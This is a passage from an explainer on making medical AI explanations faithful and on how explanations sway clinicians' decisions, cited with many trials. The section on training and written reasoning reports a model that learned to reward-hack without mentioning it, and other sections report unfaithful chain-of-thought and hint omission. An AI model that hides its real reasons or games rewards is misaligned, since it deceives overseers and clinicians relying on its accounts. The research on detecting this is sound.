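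The calculation is faithful in the narrow sense that anyone can rerun the model and check it. But many different changes may cancel the same alert, and the software has to choose which to display. It may choose an impossible one, such as making the patient ten years younger, unless developers rule such changes out. Readers may also mistake a statement about the model for one about the patient. For example, intravenous fluids might lower the patient's lactate, and therefore the score, while the infection continued.

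### Similar patients and heat maps

Some systems predict by comparing the current patient with past ones. For example, a system might find the 50 most similar past patients and, if 20 of them had sepsis, estimate the risk of sepsis at 40%. Showing the doctor some of those 50 patients is a faithful explanation, provided the software doesn't pick only the dramatic cases.

If another kind of model produced the 40% and a separate search finds the similar patients, the search is a second calculation with its own measure of similarity. It might match patients on age and sex when the model relied on lactate. Developers can instead search for patients whose data produce similar patterns of activity inside the model. This is closer to what the model computed, but a doctor may not be able to see what those patients have in common.

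The same difficulty affects image models designed to work by comparison. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues built one that identifies birds by matching parts of a photograph to parts of training photographs and adding up the matches. The matches do produce the output, but Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues found in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that a match could depend on traces of image compression that people barely notice, so a person who saw two similar wings would have guessed the wrong reason for the match.

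Heat maps are the usual choice for other image models. Many of them measure how much the output would change if each pixel or region changed slightly. Rudin uses two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky to illustrate the ambiguity that Ghassemi and colleagues criticised. One map shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other shows the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look almost the same.

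Some heat maps hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's internal numbers with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. A map that reflected what the model computed should have changed greatly. Maps from Grad-CAM, a common method, did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, barely changed because that method largely traces edges in the picture. The check takes little effort, and any buyer of an image system can ask for the result.

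### Three kinds of account from a language model

A language model can describe its reasons before it answers, when someone asks afterwards, or after special training.

**Chain of thought** is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model takes in everything it has already written each time it produces a word, so the written steps can be part of the computation. But it also computes a great deal between words, and may settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer immediately. The answer changed more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on some easier science questions, so most of the written reasoning on those science questions made no difference to the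 answer.

A hospital that buys access to a commercial model may not see this text anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed suppliers' documentation in May and found that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but withheld the original. Anthropic offered the full text or a machine-written summary, but some of its newest models showed neither by default. Summarizing adds another step at which the real reason can be left out.

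**An explanation requested afterwards** is new text that the model writes from whatever is in the conversation. If the original reasoning is no longer there, the model can only reconstruct a likely reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that language models may give coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to agree with the user. A doctor who asks "Was it the lactate?" makes the model more likely to answer "yes", whether or not that is true.

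**Trained self-explanation** tries to fix this by training the model on questions about itself whose answers are known. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found these answers by experiment. For example, they removed part of a question, such as a hint, recorded whether the model's response changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result. They also trained copies to describe internal features, patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text, such as the names of cities.

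A small Llama model trained to describe its own internal features scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions. A model of similar size from another family, trained on the same task, scored 70, and a much larger Llama scored at most 74. A method that prompted the original small Llama without training it scored 40. Training therefore helped a lot, and having the same internals as the model being described added a smaller gain. However, close relatives of the small Llama did just as well, which suggests that similar internals are enough.

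Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the copy while the original model stays fixed. A hospital using this method would need to show that the copy still describes the model that makes the recommendations, and to repeat the check after every update.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding the model directly for honest explanations. The software changes one factor in a case and records whether the decision changes. The model receives the reward if its explanation mentions a factor that changed the decision or leaves out one that did not. Omissions are rewarded too because a model rewarded only for mentioning real causes could list every factor.

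Researchers disagree about whether language models have real access to their own workings, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It covers an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment it covers, by Song and colleagues, models' statements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

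In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept in about a fifth of trials. Lindsey concludes that models can sometimes report their internal states accurately, but that apparent introspection is often an illusion.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation than introspection for results like those of Li and colleagues. A model's internal numbers are already in a format it can use, whereas another model needs them translated, so the first model's advantage in describing them doesn't prove that it introspects. A hospital needs to know how often the explanations are right, and it can test that without settling the question of introspection.

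### Why a narrator does not know the reasons

The sepsis model is a statistical formula that doesn't write text, so a supplier may attach a language model to turn its output into sentences. If the language model receives only the patient's record and the 40%, it has no information about how the formula reached that figure. It will write a plausible explanation, probably that high lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest sepsis. That explanation is medically sound, but it may misdescribe how the formula produced the score. The formula might have relied heavily on how many blood tests the doctors had ordered, which textbooks don't list as a sign of sepsis.

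A hospital can expose the problem by giving the narrator the same record with a false risk score, such as 5%. If the narrator explains this low risk as fluently as it explained the real score, its explanations carry no information about the model.

A language model that writes the explanation is safer if it is given the Shapley shares and the counterfactual and only puts them into words. Software still has to check each number and named input against the calculation, because the model may add a reason that isn't in it. For a handful of standard sentences, a fixed template with blanks for the numbers works just as well and doesn't need this check.

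### Changing the factor the explanation names

If an explanation names lactate as the reason for a score, the simplest test is to change the lactate value and run the system again. Testers should also change inputs that the explanation leaves out. If changing one of those affects the score more than changing the lactate value did, the explanation omits the main reason.

A test that checks only a yes-or-no output can miss a real cause. Suppose the ward's alert threshold were 12%. With an average lactate the risk would be 15%, and with average blood pressure 25%, so changing either one alone would leave the alert in place. The test would miss both factors, although together they account for all the risk above the average. Testers should record the change in the score as well as whether the alert disappears.

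Language models can give different answers to the same question, which complicates testing. If a model recommends treatment in 70% of runs on an identical case, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) even though the inputs haven't changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that testers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. Testers should run both the original and the altered case repeatedly and compare how often the model recommends treatment in each.

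Testers can also ask the language model to propose the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores such proposals on whether the edited text reverses the model's answer, how small the edit is, and whether it changes the parts that people consider relevant. Size matters because a model could reverse almost any answer by rewriting the whole case. In a 2025 paper, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues found that models usually reversed their answers with edits much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little to reverse the answer. A doctor should not rely on a language model's "I would have decided otherwise if..." until someone has checked it by running the altered case.

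### Planting a hint

In this test, researchers add a clue to the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the test well known. In one version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and the models then favoured A on new questions. In another, the user suggested an answer. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy more, by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the clue.

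Two years later, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models that write long chains of thought. It used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it.

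These figures describe old models, and the test is getting harder to use because planted hints sway newer models less easily. If a hint doesn't affect the answer, the test shows nothing about the explanation. When an explanation doesn't mention a hint, the omission is also ambiguous. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an account can be incomplete without being false, since any short explanation leaves something out. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of honesty, but an explanation that accurately describes a patient's breathing rate and omits the factor that decided the case would still mislead the doctor.

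### Predicting the system's next answer

An explanation that gives the real reasons should help a reader predict what the system would do in a slightly different case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test that works even when models resist hints. One language model judges a case, perhaps whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

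score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical. Each pair matched an original case with a real record that differed in at most two features, which avoids SHAP's problem of impossible patients. On average, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors, depending on the model. They helped most with diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). The models' written reasoning led to the same conclusion as the explanations they addressed to users.

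Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped people as well as language models predict a model's answers to altered questions, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

Still, well over half the errors remained in the study by Mayne and colleagues, and some explanations were misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was around 7% for the strongest models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it swerved into the men. In the breast cancer cases, explanations were 1.8 times as likely as usual to mislead when the altered patient differed in radiation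 therapy, but no more likely than usual when the patient differed in tumour grade, the most influential input.

Random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall. The researchers ran one model, Qwen3-32B, repeatedly and calculated that perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have removed 78% of the errors, whereas its explanations removed 36%.

The study also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the other model's explanation gave about 90% of the benefit, so most of what readers gained was probably general knowledge about heart disease or diabetes that any capable model has. This result doesn't justify relying on the narrator on the sepsis ward, because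 language models learn from much the same text and tend to weigh symptoms in similar ways, while a formula fitted to one hospital's records can pick up patterns that appear in no textbook.

These tests gave the models no obvious incentive to conceal anything, and an average is weak evidence about the worst case. A hospital could run the same test on its own system's recommendations, using a few hundred altered records.

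### What training does to written reasoning

A model can pass these tests at purchase and fail them after an update. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon*, released in October 2026. One training run acted directly on the model's written reasoning, and Google measured how this affected reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

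During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning likely caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

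A well-meaning medical supplier could cause the same problem by training the model on doctors' ratings of its explanations. Doctors might well give a low rating to an explanation that lists "no colleague has ordered a lactate test" as a reason for a low risk. The model would then learn to leave that reason out while still relying on it. A reward based on whether a factor changed the output avoids this, because it doesn't depend on anyone liking the reason.

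Ordinary progress may also make written reasoning less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities of OpenAI models. The first, solving problems without writing out any steps, improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some design changes. The second, controlling what the written reasoning contains, can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call these imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they point to models that are harder to monitor through their reasoning. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence linking better text prediction to unwritten reasoning.

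For now, a model's reasoning is still worth reading, because it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching the model's actions and outputs alone, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes. Where other training has made the reasoning less informative, it may be possible to repair it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's eventual output. They tried it on three models with this problem, and it improved all three. Catching misbehaviour is a different task from explaining a diagnosis, so a hospital would need to test whether the gain carries over.

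### Matching the method to the system

For the sepsis ward, a readable model is the best starting point if it predicts about as well as the alternatives. If it doesn't, the hospital can use an opaque predictor, with Shapley shares to identify the main inputs and a counterfactual to show what a new lactate result could change. A fixed template can put both into words. A language model's own account is better suited to advice that a language model produced, and the hospital should check that account against the record before relying on it.

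| Method | Type of system | Speed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Predictors that use laboratory results, vital signs and similar data | Immediate | Overlapping inputs can make individual weights misleading |
| Shapley shares | Any predictor with a list of inputs | Fast for decision trees, often slow for other models | Joint effects disappear into individual shares, and some comparisons involve impossible patients |
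| Counterfactual | Any predictor the hospital can rerun | Fast for one chosen input, slower for a search | Readers may mistake it for advice on treatment |
| Similar past cases | Systems that predict by comparing cases | Fast | For other systems, the search may use a different idea of similarity |
| Heat map | Image models | Usually fast | It shows where the model responded but not to what |
| Chain of thought | Language models that write out reasoning | Delays the answer | It can omit whatever the model computed without writing |
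| Explanation requested afterwards | Any language model | Takes one more reply | It may be a plausible reconstruction |
| Trained self-explanation | Language models that the developer can retrain | Fast in use, after extra training | It may stop matching the model after an update |
| Narration by a second model | Any system, if the narrator receives calculated reasons | Takes one more reply | It can invent reasons the predictor never used |

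## How explanations change people's decisions

An explanation can accurately give the reasons for a recommendation without improving the person's decision. Researchers measure the effect of explanations by comparing people who receive advice with an explanation to people who receive the same kind of advice without one. On average, explanations make decisions only very slightly more accurate. That average can hide two larger, opposing effects, because people often follow explained advice more readily, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

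### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people sorted cases into categories, and some received an AI prediction with a feature attribution, a counterfactual or similar examples. Haag measured the effects in standard deviations to compare them across tasks.

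Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with unexplained advice (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outperform someone with no help about 64% of the time and someone with unexplained advice about 53% of the time.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. If a supplier compares wards that have an explained sepsis alert with wards that have no alert, it could credit the explanation with gains that a prediction of "40%" would have produced without one.

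Even the overall gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups. The average gain over unexplained advice was 0.28 in the four high-risk experiments and 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

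The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = .49). The average effect on accuracy was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still be modestly helpful or harmful. For now, designers have better grounds for choosing a method by its faithfulness than by its average effect on accuracy.

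Haag counted only correct answers, not decision time or anything people learned for later cases. In some experiments, the unexplained advice also included a confidence score, so those experiments compared two kinds of disclosure.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret pictures. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

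The table shows how far each kind of help moved people's accuracy from what they achieved without AI, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy. Overall, the four kinds of help did not differ significantly. But whether the AI was right affected people's accuracy significantly more when they read the language model's explanations than when they saw only the diagnosis (p = .035).

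The overall figure depends on how often the AI is right:

overall change = (share right × gain) − (share wrong × loss)

For the language model, this is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. Compared with the diagnosis alone, its explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The explanations would therefore do harm on average if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, assuming that people reacted to them in the same way.

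This average also gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles, so the AI mainly reduced false alarms.

The explanations of wrong diagnoses often sounded reasonable. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a textbook warning sign of melanoma, and a lay reader could see it in the photograph and agree, without knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. According to Zewe's MIT News report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

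*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 257 medical students in Wuhan. For each of 15 written cases, the students divided 100 points among five possible drugs according to how likely each was to be the right treatment. They did so again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. The advice was right in about 73% of cases, and half the students also received an explanation of it.

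When the advice was right, students without explanations put an average of 87.4 points on the correct drug and students with explanations put 93.7. When the advice was wrong, the averages were 14.3 and 9.4. Explanations therefore raised the average by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 3.3.

The researchers also inferred how accurate the students believed the AI to be from how far they moved their points. When the advice was right, students behaved as though the AI was 84% accurate without explanations and 88% accurate with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. The students had some sense of which advice was bad, but explanations raised their trust in good and bad advice by about the same amount.

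When students initially favoured the correct drug and the AI recommended another, explanations reduced the final points on the correct drug from 35.7 to 21.3. When they initially favoured a wrong drug and the AI recommended the correct one, explanations raised those points from 74.6 to 88.4. On the sepsis ward, a doctor in the first group's position might correctly suspect that a seizure raised the lactate, then give up the idea after reading the AI's fluent paragraph about infection.

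Khanna and colleagues also compared a single recommendation with a pair of options and their probabilities, such as "70% drug B, 30% drug A". They concluded that probabilities made explanations more harmful, because explanations of wrong advice lowered students' scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference of 3.5 points has a margin of error of about six. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and explanations also put more points on the correct drug than those who saw a single explained recommendation (11.6 against 7.3), possibly because the second option was sometimes correct. The experiment gives hospitals little reason to hide probabilities.

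### Persuasive wording and screening decisions

If explanations work partly by persuasion, their wording should matter. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people recruited online, who predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three groups also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

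None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and persuasive explanations showed a similar trend. The effect was weaker with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong.

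The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. Timing began only once the full text was on the screen, so the delay did not include the time the words took to appear. A more emphatic sepsis alert could use up some of the doctor's ten minutes without improving the decision.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a field experiment in a working organisation, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposed innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

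Both groups with AI outperformed the people who worked alone. Written reasons made evaluators follow the AI's recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendations. Evaluators with AI were particularly likely to agree with it when they rejected an idea. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that written reasons led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. Losing even a few such ideas could matter a great deal to an organisation looking for exceptional ones.

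### Primary care physicians and dermatologists

In a harder task, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to look at photographs of skin conditions and type up to three possible diagnoses. As they typed, the software suggested matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. Accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when the AI's diagnosis came without an explanation, and least, by 17.7 points, when it came with a language-model explanation. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .27), so the safest conclusion is that explanations did not measurably improve these physicians' accuracy.

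Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, which may be partly right. But the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so their scores had little room to fall. The lay participants started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their scores far more. A physician might also switch from one wrong diagnosis to another that the AI suggested, which would not change measured accuracy.

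The researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They classed people as "deferential" if all their correct answers came on photographs where the AI was right. This was more common among students than among physicians, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. However, the measure has the same weakness, because a student who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the two or three photographs it got wrong would also count as deferential.

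Language-model explanations helped physicians judge which of their answers were likely to be correct. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can tell which diagnoses are likely to be wrong knows when to ask a specialist, a benefit that accuracy alone does not measure.

The study also compared two workflows. In the human-first workflow, people recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. In the AI-first workflow, they saw the advice at once and reconsidered later with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both workflows, both among lay people and among physicians.

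The AI-first order increased the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with language-model explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), Xu singles out this result as particularly strong deference. However, the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 each, so 19 points is roughly four physicians.

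Specialists can gain a little from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations (p = .013; each figure is the mean of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Unlike the primary care physicians, these doctors were right often enough for bad explanations to hurt them, so the result is better evidence that experts can benefit. But each dermatologist worked under both conditions, so practice may account for some of the gain. For this reason, Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support.

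### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable trial of language-model explanations comes from radiology. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

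- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each.
- The step-by-step explanation gave one diagnosis and the reasoning behind it.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, 9.7 points higher than those given lists, and 7.2 points higher than those given the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations, at about 209 words against 189, so the advantage over lists did not come from longer text.

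The formats also differed slightly in accuracy. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly (80%) when the researchers asked it to explain step by step, and 15 (75%) when they did not.

That patient accounts for five points of each radiologist's score, so the better advice would explain five of the 7.2 points if it had turned every radiologist's answer from wrong to right. A more realistic estimate is lower, since some radiologists would have diagnosed the patient anyway. If 40% would have done so without correct advice and 90% did so with it, the better advice would explain 2.5 points. On these assumptions, between a third and two-thirds of the gain came from better advice, provided that the two formats otherwise failed on the same patients.

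Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step format still had a significant advantage (p = .016). They then looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with the standard output and 95.8% with lists, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. As the researchers point out, this comparison leaves out the patients for whom the choice of format mattered most, but those are also the patients for whom the quality of the advice differed.

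They attribute the gain to radiologists being able to inspect the reasoning and spot mistakes. The figures support this only in comparison with the lists of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 25% to 31% of the time with the standard output, so the added reasoning did not help them reject more errors. With lists, they followed a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because seeing five named possibilities made the list look complete.

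The step-by-step format probably worked better than the standard output because GPT-4 gave better advice and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept it when it was right. That benefits patients, but it is weak evidence that explanations help doctors catch errors. Each group also had only 23 to 30 radiologists. When the researchers adjusted for experience and other personal differences, the gap over the standard output was 7.0 points but no longer significant (p = .08).

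### Why the trials disagree

Expertise may explain why the lay people and the dermatologists responded differently. Xu argues in the Columbia article that an expert can compare an explanation with existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

Expertise does not always protect people from wrong advice. The radiologists had an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, and most of them still followed wrong diagnoses at the top of a list. In the Wuhan experiment, explanations of wrong advice especially harmed the more able students who were suitably unsure of their answers, lowering their results by 12.4 points. Experts are better able to catch errors, but they also have more correct judgments to abandon. This second effect was hidden among Xu's primary care physicians because their accuracy was low to begin with.

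Another possibility is that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's prediction. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of earlier experiments. They hold that describing how the AI reasoned is not enough, and that most decision tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

Mazes are an exception because the explanation lets people check the answer. If software draws a route to the exit it says is right, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues could not check predictions this way. An explanation might include the fact that a student studies five to ten hours a week, which the participant can confirm in the table on the screen, but this does not show whether the student passed. The evaluators in Lane's experiment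 also had no way to look up whether an unproven idea would succeed.

Medical explanations often mix claims that a reader can check with claims they cannot. A student in Wuhan could confirm that the explanation quoted a patient's cholesterol correctly, but might not know the treatment guidelines behind the choice of drug well enough to judge it. The accurate cholesterol figure may even have made the rest of the explanation more believable. An explanation that correctly describes a mole as asymmetrical may have the same effect.

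The same distinction may help explain why, in the two experiments by Cohen and colleagues, written explanations worked better for law-school questions, whose arguments are written out in the text, than for visual puzzles.

Checking also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide it is not worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes and a simulated AI in five studies with 731 people. They varied the difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of the explanations and the payment for correct answers.

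In maze-solving experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They made little difference with easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. Over-reliance also fell when people had more money at stake. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make the AI's answers easy enough to check.

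In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × value of correcting it > cost of the check

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system's sepsis alerts are wrong 20% of the time and that correcting an error is worth an hour of a doctor's effort. Reading a general paragraph about sepsis takes one minute and reveals 5% of errors. Its expected value is 0.2 × 0.05 × 60, or 0.6 minutes, so a busy doctor is right to skip it. Repeating an old lactate test takes five minutes and reveals 60% of errors, which is worth 7.2 minutes. The alert should therefore lead with the age of the lactate result and the option to repeat the test. Even a well-written summary of the signs of sepsis would mostly describe the disease in general, which wouldn't help the doctor judge whether this patient has it.

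The effort of checking advice does not fully explain why people trust it when it is wrong. In a study in Wuhan, students earned more for accurate answers, which also increased a donation to patients with a serious nerve disease, but they still trusted wrong advice more when it came with reasons. Incentives help people who can check advice but have little motivation to do so, and help much less when people lack the knowledge to check.

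It might also matter whether the model that wrote the explanation had made the decision. In the dermatology study, separate image models diagnosed the skin conditions, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for their answers. This narrator arrangement can hide a model's real reasons. But having the same model do both jobs did not prevent over-reliance in Wuhan or in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, where GPT-4o made and explained the recommendations and people still followed more of its errors. GPT-4 also explained its own diagnoses to the radiologists, with better results.

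None of these trials compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one for the same advice, so they cannot show how much faithfulness affects people's decisions. Faithfulness should matter most when the explanation identifies something the reader can act on, such as an old lactate result. When the reader can only judge whether the text sounds sensible, a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may be just as persuasive as an invented one.

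Whether people can check an explanation accounts for the results better than their expertise or the explanation's source does, but the evidence comes mainly from maze experiments and from comparisons between dissimilar experiments. A stronger test would be to give doctors the same recommendation with reasons they either could or could not check at the bedside.

### What better models would change

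All the language-model explanations in these trials whose source is known came from GPT-4V, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the error rates are out of date. The extra accuracy that Spitzer and colleagues got by asking for step-by-step reasoning is also out of date, since many current models reason at length before answering without being asked. A repeat of the radiology trial might find no difference in accuracy between the formats, which would make it easier to isolate the effect of the explanations.

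Better models would help less when the data cannot support the prediction, as when twelve facts about a student are used to predict whether the student will pass a class. Those facts will never determine the outcome exactly. Marusich and colleagues generated new explanations with more recent models and found the texts and accuracy similar enough that they did not expect substantially different results from people.

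People will probably still tend to follow fluent explanations from newer models, because the tendency depends on the reader. Khanna and colleagues predict that more advanced models will make the problem worse by writing more persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers alike. Each wrong answer may mislead readers more, but more advanced models should also give fewer wrong answers. If the effects in Wuhan stayed the same and the AI's accuracy rose from 73% to 95%, the net benefit of explanations would grow from 3.3 points to 5.7.

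If a system is 95% accurate, a doctor who accepted every recommendation would also be right 95% of the time. The doctor could improve on that only by catching some of the 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. If persuasive explanations reduced the number caught from 20 to 5, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, and a hospital that tracked only the average could easily miss the drop.

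## How to time the explanation and order the steps

Checking an explanation takes time, and the doctor on the sepsis ward has only ten minutes for that and everything else. A designer can draw up a time budget to work out how much explanation will fit. The designer also has to decide when the system may interrupt and whether the doctor should form a judgment before seeing its advice.

### Working backwards from the deadline

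A time budget covers six stages: detecting the problem, computing the score and its explanation, noticing the alert, reading it, checking it and acting. The easiest method is to start with the deadline and subtract the time for the stages that nobody can shorten. The remaining time is for reading. These invented figures compare the ward with a decision that an air traffic controller must make in 30 seconds.

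| Stage | Doctor, ten minutes | Controller, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 10 s | 1 s |
| Computing the score and explanation | 2 s | 1 s |
| Noticing the alert | 90 s | 5 s |
| Reading it | 20 s | 5 s |
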